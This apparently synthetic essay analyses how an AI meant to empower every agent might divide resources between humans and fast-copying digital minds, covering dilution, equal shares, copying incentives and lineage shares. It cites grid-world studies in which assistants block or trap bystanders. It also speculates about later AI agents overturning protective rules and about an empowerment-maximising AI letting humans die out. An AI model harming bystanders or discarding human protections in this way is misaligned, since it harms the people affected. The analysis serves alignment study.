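# Guaranteed minimums or proportional shares when an AI empowers every agent

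## What it means to empower every agent, and how existing beings are diluted

Universal empowerment is a proposal that an advanced AI system should try to increase the power of every agent. An agent is anything that chooses among actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, an octopus, or a mind running on computer hardware. More familiar proposals would have the AI follow one person's instructions or humanity's values. Universal empowerment differs from these mainly in covering all agents, and part of its appeal is the claim that a broad aim would be more stable than a narrow one.

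Empowering every agent also means dividing scarce resources, because power depends on things like energy, land and computing hardware. If an AI divides these among all agents, each group's share depends on how many other agents exist. There are about eight billion humans, but digital minds, which run on computers and can be copied, could become far more numerous. A rule for dividing resources therefore has to specify how much existing beings keep as others arrive, and who gives something up so that they can keep it.

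### Empowerment as a quantity

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) introduced empowerment as a technical measure in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. Designers of artificial agents usually have to craft and adjust a new utility function, a score for the agent to maximise, for each task. Klyubin and colleagues wanted one function that would work for any body with sensors and some means of acting. They defined empowerment as the information-theoretic capacity of the agent's actuation channel.

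A channel, in information theory, is anything that carries a signal from a sender to a receiver, with or without noise. A telephone line is the standard case. Here the channel is the world itself: the agent sends by acting, and it receives some time later through its own sensors. Write A for the agent's actions over some stretch of time and S for what it senses afterwards. Empowerment is then

E = max I(A; S), with I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

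where H(S) is the uncertainty about the later sensation, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows which action the agent took. The difference between them varies with how often the agent uses each action, so the maximum runs over all the ways of mixing its actions.

Suppose an agent has k actions, and each leads with certainty to a different outcome. Knowing the action then leaves no uncertainty about the outcome, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when all k outcomes are equally likely, and it then equals log2 k. A person in front of two unlocked doors that lead to different rooms has 1 bit of empowerment, and with eight such doors, 3 bits. Eight doors that all open onto the same corridor give 0 bits. Noise also lowers empowerment. If a faulty mechanism swaps the two rooms one time in ten, the two doors give only about 0.53 bits.

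Two properties of the measure matter for dividing power among many agents. First, it is logarithmic, so doubling the number of outcomes an agent can reach adds one bit, whether the agent starts with two outcomes or two billion. Second, it counts what an agent could bring about, not what it does or how much it enjoys the result, so it applies to a digital mind as readily as to a human, even if we don't know whether the digital mind feels anything.

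The 2005 definition has known weaknesses. An agent scores very high if it faces a mirror, or a computer that echoes whatever it types, because its later sensations perfectly reflect its actions even though it has changed nothing important. Later researchers often replace the agent's sensations with the future state of the world, which mostly removes this problem. A harder problem is that capacity includes actions no real agent could find. For example, some string of characters that a person could type tonight would give them billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and a naive calculation treats that money as already within their power. Researchers are still working on better variants. *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* (Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, 2025) is one example, co-written by one of the three researchers who proposed the 2005 definition.

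### From one agent's power to everyone's

Klyubin and colleagues had in mind an agent that raises its own empowerment. The fullest informal defence of having an AI empower others is a forum essay by Cannell (2022), *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. The essay starts from instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same means. Sugar gives a bacterium more time and more places to go, status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more of nearly everything on offer. If power is useful for almost any goal, an AI can help a person a great deal over the long run without knowing that person's goals. Cannell concludes that a safe AI "simply needs to empower us" and does not need a detailed model of human values.

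That would avoid considerable difficulty, because values are hard to state and hard to infer from behaviour, and they change. Cannell adds that the values that depart furthest from empowerment are also the most likely to drift as people change, so an AI that mistakenly fixed them in place could do lasting damage.

The essay's central argument is that at least one of four claims must be true: instrumental convergence is false, an approximate drive for empowerment is of no use to a general AI, such an AI will not form models of itself and others, or the difference between a selfish AI and an altruistic one comes down to whose empowerment it maximises. Cannell finds the first three implausible and so accepts the fourth. On this picture, both AIs predict how the world would go under different plans, identify the agents in each predicted future, and estimate how much power those agents have. The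 selfish AI scores a plan by its own power, while the altruistic AI scores it by the power of others. The machinery is otherwise the same, and Cannell argues that nearly all objections that the altruistic version could never work also apply to the selfish version.

Some small-scale experimental support exists. Cannell describes work by Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an artificial assistant tries to increase the number of states that a "leader" can reach, with no information about the leader's rewards. In a simple grid world, the assistant opened a door for the leader and, when it planned far enough ahead, moved out of the way of a tunnel with a reward at the end. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the tunnel because the leader seemed to have few options there. In a game of tag, assistants trained this way protected their leader better than assistants trained by direct supervision.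 These tests had only one leader, so they don't show what an AI should do when it cannot increase one agent's options without reducing another's.

A person may also reasonably give up some power for other things they want. Cannell concedes, in a reply in *All of Stephen Zhao's Comments + Replies*, that an AI that cared only about someone's empowerment would always prefer long-term gains to a $100 meal, and that empowerment stands in only for the long-term part of what people want. In *Reaction to “Empowerment is (almost) All We Need”*, the forum writer Ryo worries that the AI might forbid people to live in ways that reduce their own power, such as retiring alone to the mountains. Ryo would rather have an AI promote the diversity of states in the universe, and suggests a working test of whether an option really gives more options to the highest number of beings.

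A comment beneath Ryo's post extends the idea of empowerment to every agent. Cannell probably wrote it, since it repeats his point that the short-term part of human wants is easier to learn. The commenter grants that it is unclear how to apply the idea to many agents at once, but suggests that an AI might seek to empower "any/all external agency in the world", weighted roughly by the observed evidence for that agency. The commenter adds that human altruism may work similarly, since children feel for inanimate objects because they take them for agents.

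This is a suggestion in a forum thread, not a worked-out proposal. The weights account for doubt about whether something is an agent, but they don't limit the combined weight of a very large population. If the evidence for agency in each digital mind were so weak that an AI gave it a thousandth of the weight of a human, ten thousand trillion such minds would still outweigh ten billion humans by a thousand to one. The evidence could also be much stronger, because a copy of a mind that plainly acts on goals gives as much evidence of agency as the original.

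### Why digital minds could become so many

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) makes the case for taking such numbers seriously. The paper is about welfare and moral claims, not empowerment, but two of the features it describes matter for empowerment too.

Digital minds could reproduce much faster than humans. Anyone with the hardware can copy software exactly and almost instantly. A human pregnancy takes nine months and produces a helpless infant, while a copied digital mind starts work as an adult. Manufacturers can keep building hardware as long as its output covers its cost, so the population could grow exponentially, or faster, until some other limit stops it. Shulman and Bostrom expect that changes which would take a human population several centuries could happen within a fraction of a human lifetime. As an illustration, a population that doubled every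 year would grow about a millionfold in twenty years.

The other feature is that digital minds are cheap to sustain. A digital mind needs no food, housing or medicine, and the virtual goods it wants tend to cost less than physical ones. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year, a ratio of 120 to 1. The two features reinforce each other. If owners keep producing digital minds until the wage of one more barely covers its running costs, wages fall towards the subsistence level of a machine, which may be too little for a human to live on. It may also be too little for older, less efficient digital minds, so newcomers put them at risk as well as biological beings.

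In a comment collected under *All of jacob_cannell's Comments + Replies*, Cannell roughly estimates that the solar energy of the Sahara alone, about 10^16 watts, would support trillions of brain-scale AIs or uploaded humans running at a thousand times human speed. This looks slightly high. At the 20 watts that Cannell's own essay gives for a human brain, the same energy would support half a trillion minds at that speed, or 500 trillion at ordinary human speed. The latter is about 50,000 digital minds for each of ten billion humans. These figures assume that all the sunlight reaches the processors as usable power and that the hardware matches the brain's efficiency, so they are better read as an upper estimate for the Sahara than as a forecast.

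Shulman and Bostrom note that counting people may be difficult because it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the same one. They also assume that a suitably built AI could be conscious. Universal empowerment doesn't need this assumption because it benefits all agents, conscious or not. The population with a claim is therefore larger, and it could become large sooner.

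### Dilution in numbers

Suppose an AI has 10^20 units of resources to hand out, where one unit is what a human needs, and there are 10^10 humans. A digital mind needs 0.001 units, which is less than in Shulman and Bostrom's energy case, but not vastly less. The AI divides everything equally among all agents and redivides it whenever the population changes.

| Digital minds | Units for each agent | Humans' part of the total | Does a human have enough? |
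|---|---|---|---|
| 10^10 | 5 billion | one half | yes |
| 10^16 | 10,000 | one millionth | yes |
| 10^22 | 0.01 | one trillionth | no |

At 20 watts each, the 10^16 minds in the middle row would use roughly as much power as the Earth receives from sunlight. The minds in the last row would use about a million times more, so they would require either a civilisation spread well beyond one planet or far more efficient hardware.

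Between the first row and the second, humans' fraction of the total falls from a half to a millionth, though each human still has ten thousand times what they need. We can call this relative dilution. In the last row humans also suffer absolute dilution, since each now holds a hundredth of what they need. With H humans, D digital minds and a budget of B, the humans' fraction of the total is H/(H + D) and each agent holds B/(H + D). Only the second expression depends on the budget, so economic growth can hold off absolute dilution for as long as it keeps pace with the population, but under an equal division no amount of growth can restore the fraction humans have lost.

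In the last row, the budget is large enough for everyone. All the digital minds together need 10^19 units and all the humans need 10^10, which is about a tenth of the budget. The humans fall short because an equal share is only 0.01 units, which is ten times what a digital mind needs but a hundredth of what a human needs. Equal division leaves every human short once the population passes 10^20, while digital minds still have enough until it passes 10^23. Shulman and Bostrom describe the same problem for a universal basic income. If digital minds have as good a claim to it as humans, an equal stipend must fall below human subsistence, towards what a digital mind can live on.

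It is more disputable whether relative dilution matters when nobody goes short. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving everything to humans, giving everything to digital minds that draw far more well-being from the same resources, or giving 99.99% to those minds and 0.01% to humans. They suggest that an ordinary human might find the third at least 90% as desirable as the first, because such a world would be so rich. In the invented example, 0.01% of the budget comes to a million units for each human. The logarithm in the empowerment measure also makes dilution look less severe. If each unit puts one more outcome within reach, a human with 5 billion units has about 32 bits of empowerment and a human with 10,000 units has about 13, so dividing a human's resources by 500,000 still leaves about two fifths of the bits.

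But some kinds of power are inherently relative. A vote has less influence as the electorate grows, whatever the voter's income. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds were an enormous majority, ordinary democratic principles would give them control of government, including transfer payments and the system of property rights. A group with a millionth of the votes may be rich but have almost no say in whether it stays rich, so relative dilution can lead to absolute dilution.

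A rule that fixes an amount for each agent works against absolute dilution, and a rule that fixes a group's fraction of the total works against relative dilution. The main proposals are these:

- Equal shares per head: divide the total by the number of agents, and divide again whenever the number changes.
- Sums that favour the weak: maximise a total over all agents in which a gain counts for more when it goes to an agent with little power.
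- Guaranteed minimums: give every agent a set amount before sharing out anything else.
- Sufficiency thresholds: let an agent's claims on others weaken or end once it has enough.
- Reserved shares: keep a fraction of the total for those who existed, or who held it, at a set date.
- A minimum with a shared remainder: pay every guaranteed minimum first, then divide what is left by one of the other rules.

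## Why a wide target might be more stable, and what that asks of a division rule

If an AI raises the power of every agent, humans will receive a smaller share as other agents multiply. Humans might still prefer it to an AI that serves only them, and one reason is moral. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, suggests that alignment may eventually need a framework for sharing the world with animals and digital minds. The forum post *Moral Alignment* presents a similar idea from Ronen Bar, that developers should align AI to be a positive force for all sentient beings instead of aligning it with human values.

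Another reason is self-interest, which would apply even to people who care only about humans. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell considers whether an empowering AI should also serve animals, aliens or the Earth as a whole, and remarks that wider conceptions of agency are "likely also more long term robust". He offers little support for this beyond the observation that some people already extend their sympathy to plants and imaginary beings. A fuller case has four steps, where a target is the class of beings whose power the AI tries to raise:

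1. If the target is a narrow class, such as humans, and the AI learns its boundary slightly wrong, some humans will fall outside it and the AI will have no reason to help them.
2. Humans may change, through enhancement or by uploading (moving their minds onto computers), until they no longer fit the class.
3. Later agents may be much stronger than the people who wrote the rule, and they are less likely to rewrite a rule that doesn't favour its authors.
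4. Therefore a target that covers every agent protects humans better than a target that names them.

This argument seems partly right. A wide target makes it less likely that an AI leaves humans out altogether, but it does much less to determine how much they receive. The claim about later agents is a guess about the motives of minds that don't exist yet.

### Mistakes about who belongs

An AI can harm those outside its target without being hostile. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, built small grid worlds containing a user, a bystander, and an assistant that tried to help only the user. The user and the bystander each walked towards goals, with boxes and walls in the way. The researchers counted the bystander as disempowered if its actions had less effect on the future with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random. They generated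 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant, and trained the assistants either to raise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The bystander was disempowered in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the kind of assistant and its training.

Some assistants blocked the bystander's path. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant learned not to move the box because freeing the bystander didn't help the user. The 96% figure came from assistants that inferred goals and could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Assistants with the same ability that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% of layouts, so an empowerment objective may harm outsiders less than some alternatives, though it is far from harmless. These were 5×5 grids, and the bystander was an outsider from the start, not a user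 whom the assistant had misclassified. Still, a human whom an AI failed to recognise as human would be in much the same position.

Current proposals for narrow targets leave this problem open. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) design an objective that aggregates power across a given set of humans, so anyone missing from the set contributes nothing to the result. Heitzig and Potham concede that very large settings are likely to raise problems with population ethics and with identifying who counts as human.

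A capable AI seems unlikely to make this mistake often about people alive today, since "human" is a fairly clear category. The case for a wide class is that humans would be further from its boundary. An uploaded person, for example, may be a borderline human but is clearly an agent. Cannell also thinks agency is relatively easy to recognise, and mentions a definition of an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently.

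But a wide class creates its own errors, because an AI could be wrong about which things are agents and about where one agent ends and the next begins. Whether a thermostat pursues a goal when it keeps a room at a set temperature depends on the definition. Cannell counts companies and other organisations as agents, so a firm with a hundred employees could count as one agent, a hundred, or a hundred and one. He even counts the two hemispheres of a brain, which usually coordinate so well that they act as one but act separately in split-brain patients. Exact copies of a digital mind raise the same counting problem.

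These mistakes would shrink each human's share, because every false member takes one too. Take the earlier invented budget of 10^20 units, divided equally among 10^10 humans and 10^10 digital minds. If the AI wrongly counted 10^12 simple controllers as agents, each human's share would fall from 5 billion units to about 98 million. A human who needs one unit could easily live on that, but a human wrongly left out would get nothing. For humans, a wide class therefore replaces some risk of losing everything with a larger risk of losing part. This is a good trade if false members are reasonably few, but 10^21 of them would put every human below subsistence.

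### Mistakes about what to raise

An AI also has to learn what to raise, and widening the class doesn't correct mistakes about that. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that value is fragile because a powerful AI that optimises the future for something missing even one important part of human values may make that future almost worthless. A future shaped without regard for boredom, for example, might consist of one excellent experience repeated for ever.

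In an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, Joe Carlsmith writes that the closest thing he finds to a formal argument for fragility is "extremal Goodhart". Two measures may agree closely in familiar cases but diverge in strange ones. An AI that searches hard enough for the highest score on the wrong measure will end up among the strange cases, where a high score on that measure is no longer evidence of a high score on the right one.

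Empowerment seems vulnerable to this. A commenter beneath *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* imagines an AI that forces a person to sit at a box, which encrypts whatever they do and uses the output to determine the fate of the universe. Each action would lead to a different future, so the person would have enormous empowerment in bits, yet couldn't steer towards any future they wanted. An AI with a wide target could do the same to every agent. Heitzig and Potham use a different measure, which counts the goals a person could reach given a realistic model of human behaviour. The box should score badly on it, because someone who can't predict the output can't use it to reach a chosen goal. But changing the measure helps just as much when the target is narrow.

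Widening the class may even make such mistakes more likely. Another commenter on Cannell's essay has no idea how to spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle, and expects an AI would learn its concept of empowerment mostly from everyday examples of humans empowering humans. It is unclear how that concept would extend to very different agents.

But fragility isn't much of a reason to prefer a narrow target. Carlsmith points out that the argument, as he states it, has no obvious limit, so it may also apply between humans. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They are alike in most respects, but at the extreme classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would empty it. If small differences in values are ruinous, an AI that serves humans still has to deal with the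 differences among them.

Carlsmith suggests that much of the danger depends on assuming that a single agent takes over and then optimises unchecked. On this view, the alignment problem is partly about the balance of power, and those with good values need enough power to protect what they care about. That need is another reason to worry about relative dilution.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay disagrees that adding powerful agents with different values is bad for those already here. Each person would have more relative power on an Earth of 800 million people than on one of 8 billion, but the commenter doubts that the smaller population would serve anyone's interests better. The commenter thinks the same may hold for 80 billion human-level agents, 90% of them AIs, as long as the AIs aren't warlike and don't form a natural coalition against humans. This seems plausible for a tenfold increase,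 since newcomers bring trade and new ideas. It is much less clear for a millionfold increase, after which humans might have little to offer that the newcomers couldn't supply themselves.

### Humans who change

A wide target has a clearer advantage if humans don't stay recognisably human. Cannell hopes to become a mind that can change bodies like clothes, and perhaps split and merge with others. If an AI with a narrow target learned what a human is from biological examples, it might conclude that an uploaded person had died and been replaced by software. An AI with a wide target might draw the same conclusion, but it would still have reason to help the upload.

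A list of specific people would be a worse target than a species. Cannell notes that an AI serving such a list might seek to end reproduction. He doesn't explain why, but it's likely because children would use resources without being on the list.

A narrow target could be widened slightly to cover humans, their descendants, and anyone continuous with an earlier human. This would solve most of the problem, including the cases of children and uploads, but not the case of copies. If an uploaded person makes a million copies and all of them count as continuous with the original, that person has multiplied their claims. If only one copy counts, someone has to decide which. Universal empowerment has a version of the same problem because, as Cannell acknowledges, an AI that raises an agent's power over time must first find that agent in each future it predicts. A wide target still covers a human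 who has changed, but it doesn't settle which later agent is that human, or whether there are now several.

A wide target also wouldn't preserve humans in their present form, so it would give little reassurance to people who want flesh-and-blood humans to exist in a thousand years. Cannell finds it plausible that even an AI devoted to human empowerment would want people to upload and would want a smaller biological population. An AI that served all agents would have no additional reason to keep human bodies.

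### Whether later agents would leave the rule alone

*Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) comes close to stating the conjecture about later agents. It proposes that different kinds of mind should align through negotiation and shared interests, and that ethics should not depend on sentience. Otherwise, highly intelligent AI systems with a different form of consciousness, or none, "may find no compelling rationale to align with us". This is a reason to doubt that such systems would respect a rule that excludes them, but it doesn't show that they would respect a more inclusive one.

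If later agents care about impartiality, they would probably treat humans fairly whatever the original rule was. If they don't, a rule's impartiality gives them no reason to keep it. The conjecture therefore matters mainly for agents between these two cases, which would honour a reasonable arrangement but would not have created it themselves. Many people behave this way towards laws they would never have proposed, but it is unclear how far this generalises to digital minds.

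The conjecture also doesn't apply to an AI whose designers succeed in giving it a lasting concern for humans. Such an AI has no motive to remove that concern merely because it favours humans, just as parents don't usually try to stop favouring their own children. The conjecture matters for agents whose values the designers did not set, or set badly, and those agents' motives are also the hardest to predict.

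Self-interest may be a firmer basis than fairness. An agent that is strong today could later meet a stronger one, so it has some reason to support a rule that protects the weak, whoever they turn out to be. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) suggests that more advanced minds might take similar precautions, guarding older species to avoid losing certain qualities and protecting beings of doubtful sentience in case they are sentient. But the paper adds that we should not expect artificial beings to treat either idea as a moral imperative. It also suggests that advanced minds may differ from one another morally much more than humans do, and that the worst could be more malicious than we can imagine. This is a serious problem for any rule that a single powerful agent could overturn, because it would then be little protection that the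 average agent is friendly.

Cannell suggests another source of stability. If different groups built AIs to empower humanity broadly, those AIs would have fairly similar aims, so they could cooperate more easily than AIs that each serve themselves or particular people. This seems a good reason for builders not to name their own firm or country as the beneficiary. It is a weaker reason to include every agent, since human builders might agree just as easily on "humanity".

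### The boundary dilemma

Even if the first three steps were sound, the conclusion would not quite follow. They would show that an AI with a wide target keeps counting humans among those it serves, but it could do so and still give them almost nothing. In the earlier example, the resources that keep one human alive could sustain a thousand digital minds. If the AI added up bits of empowerment, a thousand minds with one bit each would score higher than one human with 32 bits, so the AI could raise the total by letting humans die out.

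Humans therefore need a guarantee as well as membership. The guarantee could name humans, or some other set of existing beings, but that would bring back the boundary the wide target was meant to avoid. The AI would have to decide who belongs to the set, people who change might fall outside it, and later agents would find a rule that favours its authors.

Alternatively, the guarantee could apply to every agent on the same terms, including newcomers, so the total required would grow with their number. One unit for each of 10^10 humans would take one ten-billionth of the invented budget, while one unit for each of 10^22 agents would take a hundred times the whole budget. Heitzig and Potham defend their strong protection for the least powerful by appealing to minimal individual rights, the idea that each individual is entitled to some minimum. That idea isn't obviously limited to humans, but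 their objective covers only humans and so avoids most of this demand on the budget.

Some guarantees are general in form but still favour existing beings, such as a share for anyone who existed before a set date. Almost any group can be described in general terms. For example, a rule could pick out the citizens of a single country without naming it, by listing the coordinates of their birthplaces. A better test is whether the description has a purpose that outsiders could accept. "Whatever each agent needs to live" has such a purpose, and would take only about a tenth of the budget in the example with 10^22 digital minds. The dispute would then be over where needs end and wants begin, and an agent that can redesign itself might choose to need more.

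A wide target also makes the dilemma less severe, because an error about a boundary may do less damage inside it. Suppose an AI serves every agent but keeps an extra share for humans. If it wrongly classifies an uploaded person as non-human, that person loses the extra share but keeps the ordinary one. In the example with 10^22 digital minds, the upload could live comfortably on an ordinary share, but a misclassified biological human would starve on it. Combining a guarantee for a named group with a wide target therefore helps those who are misclassified only if they can live on an ordinary share.

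### Four tests for a division rule

The argument for a wide target and the objections to it suggest four tests for any rule that divides power or resources among agents.

A division rule should tolerate mistakes in identifying and counting agents. We can test a rule by supposing that the AI wrongly excludes one human in a thousand, counts ten controllers as agents for every real agent, or counts some agents several times, and then working out what each person has left. A good rule would still leave people with enough after modest mistakes of each kind, including the people the AI was mistaken about.

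The division rule should give no group a creation incentive. If a group with n members receives T(n) in total, and creating and sustaining one more member costs c, then whoever controls the group's resources gains from adding a member when T(n + 1) − T(n) is greater than c. For digital minds c could be very small, so even a slight increase in the total might be enough. Splitting one agent into several would have the same effect if the AI counted the parts separately. People may still have children or make copies for other reasons, and this test doesn't require the rule to discourage that.

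The rule should be acceptable to agents who might later hold power. We can test this by imagining humans as the late arrivals. Many humans would want to change the arrangement if an older species had reserved half the Earth's land for a few thousand of its members, but far fewer would object if it had reserved one island. Strong agents might still break a rule that passes this test, but they would have less to gain by doing so.

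Finally, a rule should not demand too much of others. How much it demands depends on what fraction of the total they must give up, and on whether that fraction grows. A fixed amount for a fixed set of people takes a smaller fraction as the economy expands, while a fixed amount for every agent takes a larger one as the population expands. Yang and colleagues found a sacrifice of this kind even with two agents. They trained an assistant to raise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, and looked at 106 layouts in which an assistant serving only the user had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of these layouts and had no significant effect in the rest, but it significantly reduced the user's reward. It weighted both agents equally, and the researchers note that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise.

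## Equal shares per head

The simplest rule that covers every agent is to divide the total resources equally, and to divide them again whenever the number of agents changes. With total resources B and N agents, each agent holds B/N, regardless of what it is made of or when it arrived. This equalises resources but not welfare. It also doesn't equalise power, because a given amount of energy may do much more for a digital mind than for a human.

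Humans have little reason to want a rule based on welfare instead of equal shares. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a basic income rationed by how much good it does would pay for a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human.

### The case for counting everyone equally

The main argument for equal shares is equal consideration, the idea that a being shouldn't get less merely because it belongs to a different group. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively apply this idea to moral status, which a being has if its interests matter for its own sake. Under their principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience don't differ in moral status merely because they are made of different materials. Their principle of ontogeny non-discrimination applies the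 same reasoning to origin, so a mind copied in a second has the same status as an otherwise identical mind that took twenty years to grow up.

Equal shares don't follow directly from these principles. They cover only beings alike in function and experience. An accurate emulation of a human brain would qualify, but Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat. Universal empowerment also covers agents that may have no experience. Equal status also doesn't require equal treatment. In Bostrom and Shulman's example, a life-saving treatment might go to a younger patient because she would benefit more, though an older patient has the same status.

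Shulman and Bostrom also mention possible exceptions. Mary Anne Warren holds that relationships can raise a being's status, as they do for pets and babies. Shelly Kagan holds that a severely cognitively disabled human has a higher status than an animal with similar faculties, because the process that created the human could easily have produced someone with typical faculties. Neither view clearly puts humans above digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom note that people may have closer social ties to the AIs that work alongside them than to human strangers on the other side of the world.

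Humans have another, particular reason to favor equal shares, which is that they might not come first if shares varied with moral status. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman moral status a "super-patient." Kagan thinks such status is possible because the mental capacities behind human status could exist to a greater degree. Under equal shares, a superintelligence and a child each get one share, so no individual gets more than a human does, although other beings could still outnumber humans.

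### What newcomers cost those already present

Economists have studied what fairness requires when the supply of something is fixed and the number of claimants grows. Thomson (1983), in *The Fair Division of a Fixed Supply Among a Growing Population*, proposed that if supporting an extra agent requires sacrifices, everybody should contribute. Economists call this condition population monotonicity. *Fair Allocation Rules*, a survey of the field, defines it as the requirement that everyone initially present should end up at most as well off as before. For a single resource, if x(N) is what an agent holds when there are N agents, then everyone already present must have

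x(N + 1) ≤ x(N).

Equal division satisfies this, since B/(N + 1) is less than B/N. Each of the N existing agents gives up the same amount, B/(N(N + 1)), and these contributions add up to one new share. If four agents hold 25 units each and a fifth arrives, each of the four gives up 5 units and the newcomer gets 20.

Population monotonicity limits how much existing agents can gain from a newcomer but not how much they can lose, so it permits any amount of dilution. It doesn't require dilution, because a rule that gave newcomers nothing would also satisfy it.

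Two of Thomson's other conditions push towards dilution. Anonymity means the rule ignores who is who, and Pareto optimality means nobody could gain without someone else losing. If all agents value a single resource in the same way, these two conditions alone force equal shares. Thomson showed that adding continuity and a technical condition on how utility is measured leaves only one general rule. Roughly, it gives each agent the same fraction of the most that agent could have hoped for. Anyone who wants to prevent dilution therefore needs a difference between agents that justifies treating them differently, such as what they need, who made them, or when they arrived.

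Equal division can violate population monotonicity if there are several resources and agents trade after the division. Suppose a human and a digital mind share 100 units of land and 100 units of energy. The human uses 0.4 units of energy with each unit of land, and the digital mind wants only energy. Each starts with 50 units of both. They trade at the price where supply meets demand, which leaves the human with all the land and 40 units of energy, and the digital mind with 60 units of energy. If a third agent arrives that wants only land, each of the three starts with a third of everything. The newcomer bids up the price of land and ends up with 56 units of it. The human gets 44 units of land and 18 of energy, and the digital mind gets 82 units of energy. The digital mind gains from the newcomer's arrival because it can sell its land for more.

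*Fair Allocation Rules* reports Kim's theorem that if preferences can vary widely enough, no efficient rule under which nobody prefers another agent's bundle will always satisfy population monotonicity. Equal division followed by trade does satisfy it when agents can easily substitute one good for another. When a rule violates it, existing agents may disagree about whether to welcome newcomers, and those who gain have a reason to bring more in. *New variable-population paradoxes for resource allocation* (Thomson 2012) describes a similar manipulation, in which an agent distorts an allocation rule by inviting someone in and letting them use some of its endowment.

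### The copying problem

Under equal shares, a group can take a larger part of the total by making more of itself. Suppose two groups of equal size hold half each. If one doubles, it has two thirds of the agents and so two thirds of the total. In general, a group that starts with a fraction f and multiplies its numbers by k ends up with

kf / (kf + 1 − f).

If a group starts with a half share, multiplying its numbers by nine raises that share to 90%, and multiplying them by 99 raises it to 99%. If the other group copies itself just as much, both return to a half, but every member is poorer than before. Both groups would have been better off if neither had copied itself, but a group loses if only it refrains.

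A group's growth rate matters more than its starting size. If two groups start at the same size, but one doubles every year and the other every two years, the faster group has about 99.9% of the total after twenty years. Bostrom and Shulman warn that without regulation, whatever reproduces best in the very short run would override the values of existing governments and electorates.

The incentive is weaker for an agent that cares only about itself. If two agents each hold half and one copies itself, each of the three then holds a third, so the original loses a sixth of the total. It gains only if the copy hands over some of its share or spends it on the same things the original would. Copies of many digital minds might do this, whereas human parents can't count on it from their children. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if an AI's goals don't refer to itself, copying it produces agents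 with identical motives.

In the invented example, the budget is 10^20 units, there are 10^10 humans, and each digital mind needs 0.001 units. Suppose the number of humans stays fixed, and one group controls all the digital minds and keeps copying them as long as each new mind brings in more units than it needs. One more mind brings in about mB/N², where B is the budget, N is the total number of agents, and m is the number outside the group. With m equal to 10^10, the group stops at about 3 × 10^16 minds. Each human then has about 3,000 units, which is plenty.

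If two rival groups of equal size control the digital minds instead, each can take from the other as well as from humans, so they stop adding minds only at about 5 × 10^22. Every agent then holds 0.002 units, which is twice what a digital mind needs and a five-hundredth of what a human needs. Competition between the groups is enough to cause this, even if neither is hostile to humans.

The same problem arises for votes. Bostrom and Shulman claim that once someone can manufacture huge numbers of minds that are sure to back a chosen cause, society must either change the rule of one vote per person or control the creation of such minds. They also claim that a universal basic income would require rules on reproduction in the short run, not only in the very long run.

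This seems right for any division by headcount, and it needn't rest on prejudice against machines. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor. Societies would probably then restrict reproduction, since a few people could otherwise bankrupt any welfare system. If those limits would be acceptable for humans, similar limits may be acceptable for digital minds.

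### What counts as one head

An AI needs to define a head before it can give each one an equal share. Bostrom and Shulman think that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one run, other things being equal, which suggests that each running copy should count. But they also think subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so a mind that runs a thousand times faster would live through a thousand years in one calendar year. Because extra speed requires roughly proportional extra hardware, until speeds become very high, the same hardware could run either one fast mind or a thousand slow ones.

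Any way of counting digital minds seems open to abuse. If every running mind counts once, a hardware owner gets a thousand shares by running a thousand slow minds but only one by running a single fast mind, even though both produce the same amount of subjective life. If the AI counts subjective time, both get equal shares, but anyone who buys more hardware gets a bigger share, which they can spend on still more hardware. If the AI counts only distinct minds, owners can make each copy slightly different so that every copy counts.

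Equal division also discourages minds from merging, even if they might otherwise want to, because a thousand minds that merged into one would lose 999 shares. If the AI counted once a year, minds could split just before the count and merge again just after it.

The AI also has to decide whether to pay each mind a lump sum or a continuing income. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to make owners frequently erase obsolete minds and replace them with newer ones. If the mind on one computer were replaced every minute, lump sums would go to about half a million minds a year, whereas only one continuing income would be paid at a time. A continuing income is therefore less open to abuse, though it still rewards running large numbers of minds.

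Because of these problems, equal shares do poorly on the test of tolerating mistakes. If an AI counts ten false agents for every real one, each real agent's share falls to one eleventh of what it should be. Agents that would gain from a miscount also have a reason to cause one.

### One share per lineage

An obvious fix is to give each lineage, meaning an original agent and all its copies, one share to divide among its members. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest that closely related instances of an AI may have collective rights and responsibilities, just as we hold people responsible for what they did years ago. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that someone who duplicates themselves might have to share their own vote with the duplicates.

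A fixed share per lineage removes the direct gain from copying. It also protects humans at a surprisingly low cost to the copies. Suppose 10^10 humans and 10^10 digital minds start with 5 billion units each, and every digital mind then becomes a million copies. Plain equal division would leave each agent with 10,000 units. Under lineage shares, each human keeps 5 billion units and each copy has 5,000. The copies get half as much as under equal division, while the humans get 500,000 times as much. (If humans had started with 99% of the total, the copies would of course have lost far more.)

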